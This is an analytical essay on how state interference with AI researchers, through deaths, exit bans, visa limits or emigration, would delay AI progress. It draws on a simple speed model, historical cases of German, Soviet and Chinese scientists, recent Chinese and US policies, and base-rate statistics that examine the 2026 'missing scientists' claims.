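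AI companies have repeated one another's advances quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, but kept the training method secret. Four months later, on 20 January 2025, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, each announced a model with broadly similar abilities and published an account of how they had trained it.

The Chinese companies didn't need OpenAI's researchers, though it isn't clear how much they discovered independently and how much they copied. Everyone could see from o1 that the approach worked, and OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' output.

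Some secrets last longer. Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals haven't yet discovered everything it redacted from METR's assessment. But if a few paragraphs in a public report could help those rivals, the knowledge isn't tacit, and somebody at Anthropic could also write it down for a new colleague.

### A simple model of delay

None of these studies gives a delay in months, but a simple model can. Suppose that a project's research speed depends on its research labour and its compute like this:

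speed = √(labour × compute)

Doubling both makes a project go twice as fast, but doubling only one makes it go about 41% faster, because the other limits its speed.

Suppose the project loses 10% of its labour for a year and then replaces it. During that year it runs at √0.9, or about 95%, of its old speed, so it loses about 5% of a year's progress. Once the replacements are fully effective, it returns to its old speed but stays about 19 days behind where it would have been.

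Labour here means effective labour, so a very productive researcher counts as more than one person. If five people in a team of 150 each contribute as much as three ordinary colleagues, those five supply about 9% of the team's effective labour.

AI systems can do research too. If they supply half the labour, losing 10% of the human labour removes only 5% of the total. Speed falls by about 2.5%, and the delay is about 0.3 months, or nine days.

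| What the project loses for a year | Cut in speed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its labour, all of it human | 5.1% | 0.6 months |
| 10% of its human labour, when AI supplies half of the total | 2.5% | 0.3 months |
| 10% of its labour, while everyone left becomes 8% less productive | 9.0% | 1.1 months |
| Half of its labour | 29% | 3.5 months |

The third row applies the top of the range in *Superstar Extinction* to everybody on the project from the first day. This is a harsh assumption, since the co-authors' losses took years to build up and the German firms seem to have avoided such losses.

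The square root is an assumption that gives labour and compute equal importance. The delay in the first row would be about 0.4 months if labour mattered less (an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5) and about 0.9 months if it mattered more (0.7). Earlier evidence that compute explains most progress at the frontier points towards the lower figure. In this model, only a very large loss of people causes a long delay.

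The model fails if the project has a step that only one person can do. Suppose she supplies 1% of the labour. According to the formula, losing her for a year delays the project by less than two days. But if nothing can proceed without her step, and a colleague needs six months to learn it, the project loses six months. The formula underestimates the delay by a factor of about a hundred because it assumes the rest of the team could cover her work by each doing a little more.

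It is hard to know how many projects have a step that only one person understands. Managers have good reasons to eliminate such steps, since people fall ill, take parental leave and accept jobs at rival companies. They usually discover one the first time the person responsible is away. The inventor studies suggest that firms generally cope when an inventor dies, but an average over hundreds or thousands of deaths could easily hide a few disasters.

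Even then, the project would probably lose at most six months. Others could try a different method, or work on the next model while someone learned the missing step.

### One company, one country and the world

If the leading company is delayed by six months and its nearest rival was one month behind, the rival takes the lead after a month, and AI progress overall is delayed by one month. In general, the overall delay is the smaller of the leading company's delay and its lead over its nearest rival.

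The nearest rivals are very close. In October 2026, the index in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* gave Google's best model 68.9%, Anthropic's 67.0% and OpenAI's 63.1%. All three companies are American, so if one of them had stalled, the United States would hardly have lost any ground either. The best Chinese model near the top of the index, from Xiaomi, scored 55.2%. (Points on an index don't convert neatly into months.)

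Open-weight models allow the clearest estimate in months. Once people have downloaded a model's released parameters, nobody can take them back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. So if every closed developer had stopped work at the beginning of December, anyone with enough computers could still have run a model about as good as the best ones available in September.

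The gap can be larger for a single country. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. The gap also depends on the ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity, one of the abilities a government would worry about most.

Three months may underestimate what the world would lose, because the figure is based on models the public can use, and the leading companies have stronger ones they haven't released. If Kokotajlo is right that the public hears about a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists, the true lead could be closer to six months or a year. Open-weight developers presumably have unreleased models too, which would shorten that lead.

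Following is also easier than leading, because developers who are behind can see which approaches worked and can sometimes train on the leaders' output. If all the leaders stopped, the followers would probably reach today's frontier within months and then slow down, because they would have nobody to copy.

None of this matters much when losses are small. If the leading company loses 10% of its researchers and is set back 0.6 months, it may still keep its lead. The runner-up limits the damage to the world only when the leader is set back a lot, such as when it loses an irreplaceable step.

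### What AI does to a researcher's importance

The assumption that AI supplies half of the research labour was only an example, but there is now some evidence to check it against. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and staff. They estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, based on benchmark scores that had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

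Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. It falls to 1.4 with models from other developers included. METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

If AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times that pace without AI. AI made it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In the model, speed grows with the square root of labour, so this takes about 2.6 times as much labour, and AI would be supplying roughly 60% of the total. With the lower speed-up of 1.4, it would be supplying about 40%. Half of the total is a reasonable guess, although benchmark scores are a loose measure of research speed and researchers were already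 getting some help from AI before October 2025.

On one reading, this makes individual researchers less important. A foreign state can't hire away or frighten an AI system, and a company that loses a researcher can run more copies of its models the same day. Those copies need chips, so a state trying to slow the company would have even more reason to concentrate on hardware.

The opposite reading is that the few people who direct the AI matter more than before. If deciding what to work on and judging the results used to take a fifth of a team's labour, and AI now does everything else almost without limit, only the directing is still scarce. A company that lost 2% of its original staff, all of them directors, would then lose a tenth of its scarce labour. In the model, this causes a delay of 0.6 months, the same as losing 10% of the whole team did before.

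Which reading is right depends on whether AI can also direct research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested part of that skill, deciding which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight open-ended tasks in AI research and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. A separate AI agent wrote all the code for the models under test, so that their programming skill wouldn't affect their results.

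Sherburn estimates that the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing to match the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. Its estimated advantage in computing was 2.3 times, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so the model could be only slightly better than the best of a few experts or much better. By this measure, the leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Sherburn found no such acceleration in the quality of the final results.

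TasteVal provides the problem, however, and choosing the problem may be the harder part. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Other human researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time.

This is some evidence that people still choose research directions better than AI does. But Baig and colleagues used human preferences as the right answers, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would score lower whenever it disagreed with them. Safety research may also be unusually hard to judge because it often depends on forecasts about systems that don't exist yet, whereas researchers trying to make models more capable can usually test their ideas by experiment.

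If the need for human direction were already holding Anthropic back, METR should have seen signs of it, such as each increase in AI labour producing less extra progress. It reported no clear bottleneck. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that AI could be improving itself without much human help within a year or so. That is a lot to infer from an assessment whose key evidence is mostly redacted. As Lorica points out, much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which need the least direction.

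For now, the second reading seems more accurate. Companies still rely on people to choose what is worth doing, and fewer people now account for more of the result. But those people may not be very hard to replace. AI now does much of the coding that used to take up experienced researchers' time, so a company that lost a research leader would have many capable people free to take over.

Progress could come to depend more on particular people if companies stopped training beginners. Waldinger found that the quality of a department mattered more to German PhD students than to their professors, and MacKenzie and Spinardi found that nuclear weapons designers learned judgement by working under older designers. If AI does all the junior work, in ten years a company might have only a few people who have learned to direct research, though by then it might not need any.

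## Where research goes when researchers are confined or driven out

A project is just as short-staffed whether a researcher dies or moves abroad, but a researcher who moves keeps working, often for a rival. States can drive researchers out by threatening them, dismissing them or refusing them visas. They can also keep researchers in with exit controls, which stop departures now but may persuade others to leave early or never come.

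### The chemists who left Germany

The Nazi dismissals did lasting damage to German universities, and they also provide the best measurement of what a receiving country gains. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) traced all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them between 1933 and 1941, of whom 26 later worked in the United States and 26 in Britain.

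Moser and colleagues chose chemistry because chemists patent their work, whereas much of the émigré physicists' work was secret. They looked at 166 technical classes of American patents in which German or Austrian chemists had been active. Sixty of these included a patent by someone who had fled to the United States, and the other 106 served as a comparison. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' classes relative to the others.

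This comparison would mislead if the émigrés had moved into fields that were about to boom in America anyway. So Moser and colleagues also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when nobody was choosing a subject with exile in mind, and the estimate rose to 71%. One likely reason is that the United States didn't get first choice of the refugees. Oxford and Cambridge were keen to hire the most prominent ones, and prejudice kept others out of promising American work. The chemical company Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, the "father" of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. Both percentages are approximate, and the estimated effect shrank most when Moser and colleagues allowed for trends that had begun before the émigrés arrived.

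The increase came mainly from new people entering the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. Established American inventors did not become more productive, and the émigrés' own patents were too few to explain the increase, since only 13 émigrés held any, 157 in all over half a century. The émigrés' co-inventors became active mainly after 1940, and the people who patented with those co-inventors were still unusually productive in the 1960s. A state that drives out a few dozen experts may therefore be helping its rivals for a generation.

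### The mathematicians who had to stay

The Soviet Union kept its mathematicians in. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* describes how the authorities opened letters to and from abroad and required special permission to publish in foreign journals. In 1936 a political campaign accused the mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his best results for foreign readers, and his colleagues then published almost entirely at home. Even after Victor Kac left in 1977, he and his former adviser, who was still in the Soviet Union, had to get around the rules by publishing together under the Italian names Gatti and Viniberghi.

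Soviet mathematics remained good in isolation, but its focus differed from that of American mathematics. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics, which was politically dangerous because it meant handling sensitive data. After the barriers between Soviet and American researchers fell, the share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled. Citations to papers from before the Soviet collapse rose 40% above their earlier trend, although many of those papers had been available in translation for years. A visiting Soviet mathematician knew how to approach a problem that Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on for 20 years, even after asking everyone in America who might help.

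Presumably Soviet mathematicians had been missing American ideas in the same way, though Borjas and Doran measured mainly the American side.

After the Soviet collapse, 1,051 of 12,224 Soviet mathematicians (about 9%) emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Before 1992, those who later moved to the United States had published an average of ten more papers each than the colleagues who stayed. Exit controls are therefore likely to hold back the people a state would most regret losing, which makes the controls more attractive to the state.

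But the United States gained less from the mathematicians than it had from the chemists. Americans who worked on the same topics as the émigrés published less and were less likely to write an outstanding paper. Some moved to weaker institutions or stopped publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the shortfall, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total number of papers.

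The probable explanation is that university jobs and journal pages were limited. In 1991, 12% of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed. Chemists could take their ideas to industry, and the number of patents isn't capped. AI falls somewhere in between. The leading companies have plenty of money for salaries, but compute is scarce, so a new arrival has to compete with colleagues for chips.

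The square-root model of research speed gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose two projects have equal compute, one with 150 researchers and the other with 300, and the smaller project's state drives out 15 equally able researchers, who join the larger project. The smaller project slows by 5.1% and the larger speeds up by 2.5%. After a year, the smaller is 0.6 months behind where it would have been and the larger is 0.3 months ahead. The state that drove the researchers out has lost 0.9 months relative to its rival, compared with 0.6 months if they had retired.

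### Specialists as spoils of war

After the Second World War, the victors moved scientists by force or something close to it. The American programme, known as Paperclip, brought about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists to the United States. Most signed contracts, but the alternative was to stay in a ruined country and possibly face the Red Army. The Soviet Union gave people less choice. Early on 22 October 1946, soldiers in its zone of Germany woke more than 2,000 specialists and put them and their families on trains to the Soviet Union.

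Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers became Americans and later built the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon. The Soviet Union housed a group of German rocket engineers on an island in Lake Seliger, gave them problems to work on and kept them away from its main design bureau. It had sent most of them home by the end of 1953. The Americans may have gained more because their engineers were willing, but they also had the more senior team. The Soviet Union still launched the first satellite in 1957, so it may have needed the captives' knowledge for only a few years.

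Captured scientists' knowledge also spread beyond the countries that had held them. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, helped develop a simple uranium centrifuge while he was a Soviet prisoner. The Soviets released him in 1956 without his notes, and he rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia. European engineers improved on the design. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan took it from the Netherlands to his native Pakistan in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran.

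The United States made a damaging mistake when it both confined and drove out Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who had helped to interrogate Wernher von Braun in 1945. In 1950 the government accused Qian of being a communist and withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to return to China, it kept him in the country for five years, partly in the hope that his knowledge would go out of date. It let him leave in 1955, and he went on to direct China's missile programme.

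Besides holding Qian, the United States refused the chemist Linus Pauling a passport for a London conference in 1952. American courts have since made this much harder, but a frightened enough government might try again. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* therefore goes too far in calling it "unthinkable" that Western governments would restrict researchers as severely as China does.

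### What China has done

China has gone furthest in trying to keep AI researchers at home. It has published some of its rules, while others are known only from press reports.

| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice to AI executives not to visit the United States | Press reports |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek staff hand over passports | Press reports |
| By May 2026 | Co-founders of the start-up Manus barred from leaving | Press report |
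| May 2026 | Leading AI staff at private firms need approval to travel | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| July 2026 | Ban on moving controlled technology abroad through staff or training | Published rule, in force |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology-trade rules | Published rule, in force |
| Late September 2026 | Some spouses and children need approval too | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
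| October 2026 | Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Published draft |

The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* dates the advice against travel to the United States to March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, officials feared leaks, American purchases of Chinese technology, and the arrest of executives as diplomatic leverage. At around the same time, DeepSeek's staff began surrendering their passports to the company, supposedly because their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. It is often unclear whether such arrangements are company policy or government guidance, but the effect on staff is much the same.

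In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies now required people in advanced AI work at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cites anonymous sources. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the story (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). Many outlets repeated Bloomberg's report, but their articles add no further evidence. The story is still believable because China has long restricted travel by state-company executives and sensitive academics, and because Bloomberg published a more detailed report in September.

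According to that second report, which 黃 (2026) summarises for Taiwanese readers in *怕都跑去美國*, some executives in AI and chips now need permission for their spouses and children to go abroad, even briefly. It is unclear whether this applies to every restricted person's family. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, adds that officials plan to lengthen the list over time. Families are presumably included because a researcher who attends a conference while her children stay in Beijing will almost certainly come back.

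The reported travel ban on Manus's co-founders is poorly documented. Manus was founded in China and had its headquarters in Singapore when Meta bought it for $2 billion. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the government also blocked the co-founders from leaving the country, but in a single sentence that gives no source or legal ground. ABC News reported the blocked deal without mentioning the founders. The ban probably happened, since a government that wanted to reverse the sale had an obvious reason to keep the sellers in the country, but it is unclear how long it lasted.

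### What the published rules allow

China's outbound investment rules, which took effect in July 2026, deal with companies rather than travellers. Article 13 forbids investors to move prohibited technology abroad by sending technical staff, organising people to work in other countries, training them there or giving technical guidance across borders, according to a translation in Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026). Investors need a licence to move restricted technology in these ways. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia points out that the rules create no new system of export approvals. They stop companies from getting round the existing one by setting up a foreign subsidiary and staffing it with their own engineers.

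The September exit rules apply to individuals. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop a citizen from leaving if she has broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. Bans on the article's other grounds last from six months to three years, but this one has no stated limit. The department must normally tell her in writing why she can't leave and how to appeal. It can skip this if notice might affect national security, so she might learn of the ban only at the airport.

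Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that the authorities may not stop someone from leaving the country solely because of her occupation or employer. Yet Bloomberg's sources describe roughly that. Both can be right, because the approval system may rest on pressure from employers, which lawyers don't count as a formal exit ban, or on an older law that lets ministries stop people from leaving if they might endanger national security. The unpublished practice would then restrict important people who haven't done anything wrong and so fall outside the published rule.

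China does not seem to have publicly used its new power to stop people from leaving the country in technology cases. Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, found no implementing rules and no reported cases by 6 November. Hamamoto works for a company that sells export-control software and has no reason to play the rule down. But the rule had been in effect for only seven weeks by then, and people barred from leaving may prefer not to talk to journalists.

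The October draft could make the exit rule apply to many more people. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) reported that officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models since June but had not yet decided anything. The resulting proposal would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). An exit ban requires a breach of technology-trade rules, so if those rules covered more technologies, more engineers could breach them and be barred from leaving. Exporters of the listed technologies already have to register in advance while the list is being completed, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

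### What the United States has done

American law controls the transfer of technology to foreigners but generally lets people leave. Hamamoto notes that showing controlled source code to a foreign engineer in California can count as an export to her home country, but the export rules don't stop an American engineer from flying abroad. The United States has displaced researchers mostly by making them feel unwelcome.

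The Department of Justice launched its China Initiative in November 2018 to combat economic espionage. Many of the cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese funding or posts rather than stolen secrets, and several collapsed. *MIT Technology Review* found in 2021 that almost 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. The department ended the programme in February 2022, conceding that it had created a perception of bias.

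Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. They also tracked actual departures using the addresses that scientists gave on their papers. A Stanford summary of that work reports that departures rose 75% after the China Initiative began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China.

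The Initiative wasn't the only cause. Departures had been rising for years, Chinese universities were offering better jobs, and the pandemic added disruption from 2020. But the scientists cited fear of prosecution among their reasons, and the government gained little from the Initiative. The Australian Institute of International Affairs describes the case of Charles Lieber, a chemist sentenced for concealing his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. He is now rebuilding his work in Shenzhen with resources he didn't have at Harvard.

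US visa policy has been inconsistent. A 2020 proclamation bars Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that support China's military. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would revoke the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, and three months later the president said that 600,000 Chinese students were welcome. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The leading AI companies can easily afford the fee but start-ups often can't, so it falls mostly on people early in their careers, the ones a country has to attract if it wants leading researchers in ten years.

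Figures on AI researchers' movements seem to conflict. The Next Web reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has dropped 89% since 2017. But researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that 87 of 100 leading AI researchers from China who were at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

Both figures can be right if newcomers have stopped arriving while established people stay. The 89% is hard to interpret because The Next Web doesn't explain whether it counts arrivals alone or arrivals minus departures. If 1,000 people used to arrive each year and 500 to leave, a rise in departures to 945 would cut the net figure by 89% with no change in arrivals. Either way the trend is bad for the United States, but a shortage of newcomers takes years to affect the senior levels of a profession, and the leading American companies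 could look healthy in the meantime.

### Which countries gain

China has gained from American policy, though perhaps less in AI than in other sciences. In 2025 ByteDance put a former vice-president of Google DeepMind in charge of its basic AI research, and Tencent made a former OpenAI researcher its chief AI scientist. The Australian Institute of International Affairs is therefore wrong to state that there have been no publicly reported high-profile moves from Western to Chinese AI companies. Still, two well-known hires and the 13 people missing from Carnegie's hundred don't amount to an exodus.

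Other countries have tried to benefit. The European Union announced €500 million in 2025 to attract researchers. Singapore has been a refuge for Chinese founders who want foreign customers and investors, although the Manus affair has made it look less safe. But a shortage of compute limits what these countries can offer frontier researchers. Someone who specialises in training runs on a hundred thousand chips has few places to go besides the United States and China, and is most likely to end up in a foreign office of an American company.

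China's own controls probably help it in the short run. They apply to people who would be hard to replace and who, judging by the Soviet mathematicians, are the most likely to leave. The harm comes later and affects different people. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious Chinese researchers may now have to choose early in their careers between staying and going. A student who expects to lose her passport once she succeeds has a reason to leave before then, and a Chinese researcher in California has a reason not to return. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told a newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

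China also offers researchers incentives. In October 2025 it introduced a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers that doesn't require an employer's sponsorship. Its leading companies depend less on researchers returning from abroad than one might expect. More than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers, for example, had never had a foreign affiliation. Losing future returnees would therefore hurt these companies but not cripple them.

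Isolation also slows research by cutting off contact with foreign colleagues. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion et al., 2023) examines how the China Initiative affected researchers in China. Those who had worked with Americans went on to publish work of lower average quality, and the effect was largest for the most productive among them. The cause was American policy, but an exit ban would break the same ties.

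AI researchers may lose less from confinement than other scientists. Papers go online the day they are finished, and the frontier companies no longer discuss their best methods at conferences. A confined researcher does miss informal talk with people who have tried things that didn't work, and nobody has measured how much that is worth. A reasonable guess is that China's controls slow its research a little each year and prevent an occasional serious loss. If the controls spread from a few hundred people to several thousand, which is possible according to The Next Web, the trade-off would get worse, because the state would be annoying many people to keep some who were never going to leave.

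### Whether it still matters where a researcher lives

A researcher who can't get a visa can often work for the same company from London, Zurich or Vancouver. Visa limits therefore exclude people less effectively and do less harm to the companies. Remote work helps much less when a state wants to confine its experts. China's outbound rules treat technical guidance given across a border like sending the engineer in person. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether remote access or even a conversation might count as a transfer of technology.

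*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) examined 20 million papers and 4 million patents and found that teams spread over several places were consistently less likely to produce breakthroughs than teams in one place. Distance may not be the only difference between these teams, and the data run from 1960 to 2020, so they mostly predate good video calls. But distance makes tacit knowledge harder to pass on, and AI companies have an extra reason to keep their most sensitive work in a few buildings, because every remote connection is another way for a spy to get in.

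Researchers who can't leave their country can still share their results abroad by releasing open-weight models. An engineer in Hangzhou who can't get permission to fly to San Francisco can release a model that start-ups there download that evening. China seems to restrict its researchers more tightly than their products. The October draft would leave much of this sharing alone, since it exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and promises simpler licensing for future open-source exports.

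That makes sense if the people are worth more than the models. Downloading a model gives its new owner an ability, but not the experience of having built it or the judgement to build the next one. A hospital or bank that only wants to use AI has little reason to care where the model's developers live. But a government that wants its own companies to lead still needs the developers, at least until AI systems can both write the code and direct the research. After that, where the chips are would matter more than where the people are, and a state would have much less reason to hold anyone's passport.

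## Whether outsiders could recognise covert interference

A researcher who loses her passport knows about it, but the rest of the world may not. Before outsiders can recognise that a state is interfering with researchers, they have to get through four steps:

1. Notice that something has happened, such as a death, a resignation or a long silence.
2. See that it is unusual, given how often such things happen anyway.
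3. Find that somebody caused it deliberately.
4. Attribute it to a particular state.

The AI research community is small and visible, so if a famous researcher died, most of the field would know the same day. Fame helps much less in establishing whether the death was unusual, deliberate or the work of a state. People can't tell that a death is unusual unless they know how many deaths to expect. They need a coroner or a detective to find that it was deliberate, and usually an arrest, a confession or good intelligence to attribute it to a state.

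In some cases outsiders have struggled to learn what happened to a researcher, and in others who was responsible. Nikolai Vavilov's colleagues abroad found his silence strange but took years to learn that the Soviet state had imprisoned him. Yahia El-Meshad's death in Paris in 1980 was clearly violent, but people still disagree about who was behind it.

### The American list of 2026

In the spring of 2026 many Americans came to suspect that somebody was killing or abducting the country's scientists. The suspicion began with a few unrelated cases. Scientific American's *Math and statistics help explain the FBI's “missing scientists” cases* starts with Nuno Loureiro, a fusion physicist at MIT, whom a gunman killed in December 2025. Investigators soon identified the killer as a former classmate who had also attacked students at Brown University, but some people online still thought Loureiro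 had died because of his research. A writer then linked him to Carl Grillmair, an astronomer shot at his home in California two months later, because both were supposedly "versed in planetary catastrophes".

Later in February a retired Air Force general, William Neil McCasland, disappeared from his home in New Mexico, and the speculation spread quickly. People looked for more cases and found three other missing people in New Mexico and three people with ties to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California. One of the JPL group was an engineer who had vanished on a hike, and the other two had died at 59 and 61.

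In *Fact-checking claims about missing, dead scientists*, written for PolitiFact, Tuquero (2026) traced 14 names that had appeared in such lists. The cases went back to 2021, although some posts put them all within a year or two. Several of the people were not scientists. The two who had worked at Los Alamos, for instance, were an administrative assistant and a construction foreman. Tuquero found no evidence for the popular claim that nearly all of them had worked together.

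On 20 April the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to the director of the FBI about "at least ten" people and asked for a briefing within a week. It acknowledged that the reports were unconfirmed and cited mainly the *Daily Mail* and the *New York Post*. Axios' *What to know about the missing scientists alarming Congress* reports that the committee's chairman, James Comer, named China, Iran, Russia and North Korea as the "usual suspects", then added that it might be a coincidence. He was discussing which state was responsible although nobody had established that the deaths were unusual or connected.

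The FBI's involvement made the theory look more credible than it was. According to CBS News' *FBI investigating deaths and disappearances of staff at secretive government laboratories*, a government source said on 16 April that the bureau was not treating the cases as a suspicious pattern. Three days later, after the president had called the matter "pretty serious stuff", the FBI's director announced that the bureau would lead the search for connections. CBS News mentions no new evidence between the two statements. Officials were reacting to the same stories as everyone else, so their decision to investigate did not make those stories more likely to be true.

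The investigators have not reported finding a plot. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, told an interviewer in April that his department had found nothing alarming so far, according to Fortune (2026). IBTimes UK's *FBI Says No Proof of Link in Cases of Missing And Dead* reports that the FBI has no evidence connecting the cases. The president also saw little sign of a link after a briefing and promised a full report, according to *Trump Says Review Finds Little Connection in Scientist Deaths and Disappearances* on the news aggregator Particle.news. The report does not seem to have appeared by early December.

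Some individual cases now have ordinary explanations. Federal investigators concluded that Loureiro's killer acted alone, probably out of personal resentment. The man charged with killing Grillmair had previously trespassed on his property. Michael Shermer notes in Skeptic's *The Mystery of Missing and Dead Scientists, Explained* (2026) that the coroner attributed one JPL scientist's supposedly mysterious death to heart disease. The family had chosen not to publish the cause. The scientist's daughter told CNN that there was "no train of logic" connecting him with a federal investigation.

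Other cases remain open. At the end of May, police identified remains from a national forest in New Mexico as those of the administrative assistant. CBS News reported in *Lab worker who vanished last year found dead in New Mexico* that the medical examiner had not yet determined how she died. McCasland was still missing in early December, though the local sheriff had found no evidence of foul play. The lack of an explanation in these cases isn't evidence that a foreign government was involved.

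### How many deaths to expect

The statistician David Hand told Scientific American that two common errors make random events look connected, one of which he calls the "near-enough" effect. Winning the lottery twice sounds miraculous until you learn that one win was a small third prize. Similarly, an astronomer who studied distant planets was near enough to a fusion physicist to go on the list.

The other error is what particle physicists call the "look-elsewhere" effect. A physicist who doesn't find the signal she predicted may search the rest of her data until she finds another bump, which is probably noise. The people who compiled the list found no series of murdered fusion scientists, so they looked elsewhere and found missing people in New Mexico.

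Hand also calculates that if about 200,000 American adults go missing every year and about 70,000 people work in areas connected with nuclear energy, roughly 50 of those workers should be expected to go missing each year. The arithmetic is right, but most people reported missing turn up fairly soon, while the people on the list had been gone for months. The expected number of long disappearances must therefore be well below 50.

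Most of the other critics count deaths. *What's With the Dead or Missing Scientists* (2026) estimates that JPL, with 4,500 employees, should have about 41 deaths a year. That is too high for people of working age, because it uses the death rate for the whole population, including the very old. heise online's *Eleven dead researchers, a supposed pattern* uses a working-age rate of 0.4% a year, which would give 18. By either estimate, the list's two deaths at JPL in three years are well within the number expected.

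For a wider group of 50,000 people in security-related research, heise online estimates about 600 deaths over three years. Random variation would typically move that total up or down by about 25. The outlet concludes that eleven cases are far too few to be suspicious.

This refutes anyone who thinks that too many scientists have been dying. It is a poor test for murder, though. If a foreign state really had killed eleven of the 50,000, the total would have risen from 600 to 611, and nobody would have seen the difference. (heise online acknowledges that its figures can't rule out a connection.)

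A better test is to count only the kinds of death that interference would cause. heise online's gun homicide rate implies seven or eight such deaths in three years among 50,000 people, though scientists are probably safer than the average American. The list contains two homicides, and neither victim worked for the laboratories included in heise online's staff total. Both cases also had a suspect with no known tie to a foreign state.

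AI researchers are fewer and younger, so each death stands out more. Suppose a group of 2,000 people has one death per 1,000 people a year, which is plausible for professionals in their thirties. On average two of them will die each year. If the deaths are independent, the chance of exactly k deaths follows the Poisson distribution, which describes how often random events pile up:

P(k) = e⁻² × 2ᵏ / k!

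The chance of five or more deaths is about 5%, so an observer who watched only one such group might reasonably find five deaths odd. But there could easily be 20 groups of this size, divided by company, country or speciality, and the observer would hear about whichever one had that many deaths that year.

| Deaths in one year | Chance in one particular group | Chance in at least one of 20 groups |
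|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14% | 95% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 66% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 28% |
| 7 or more | 0.5% | 9% |
| 8 or more | 0.1% | 2% |

So in two years out of three, at least one of the 20 groups would have more than twice its usual number of deaths by chance alone. Over five years, this is almost certain to happen at least once.

The American list was much looser than this, because its compilers could choose the profession, employer and period after seeing who had died, and could count disappearances as well as deaths. Each choice creates more groups in which a coincidence can turn up. Shermer adds that the compilers ignored the far larger number of people in the same fields who were alive and well.

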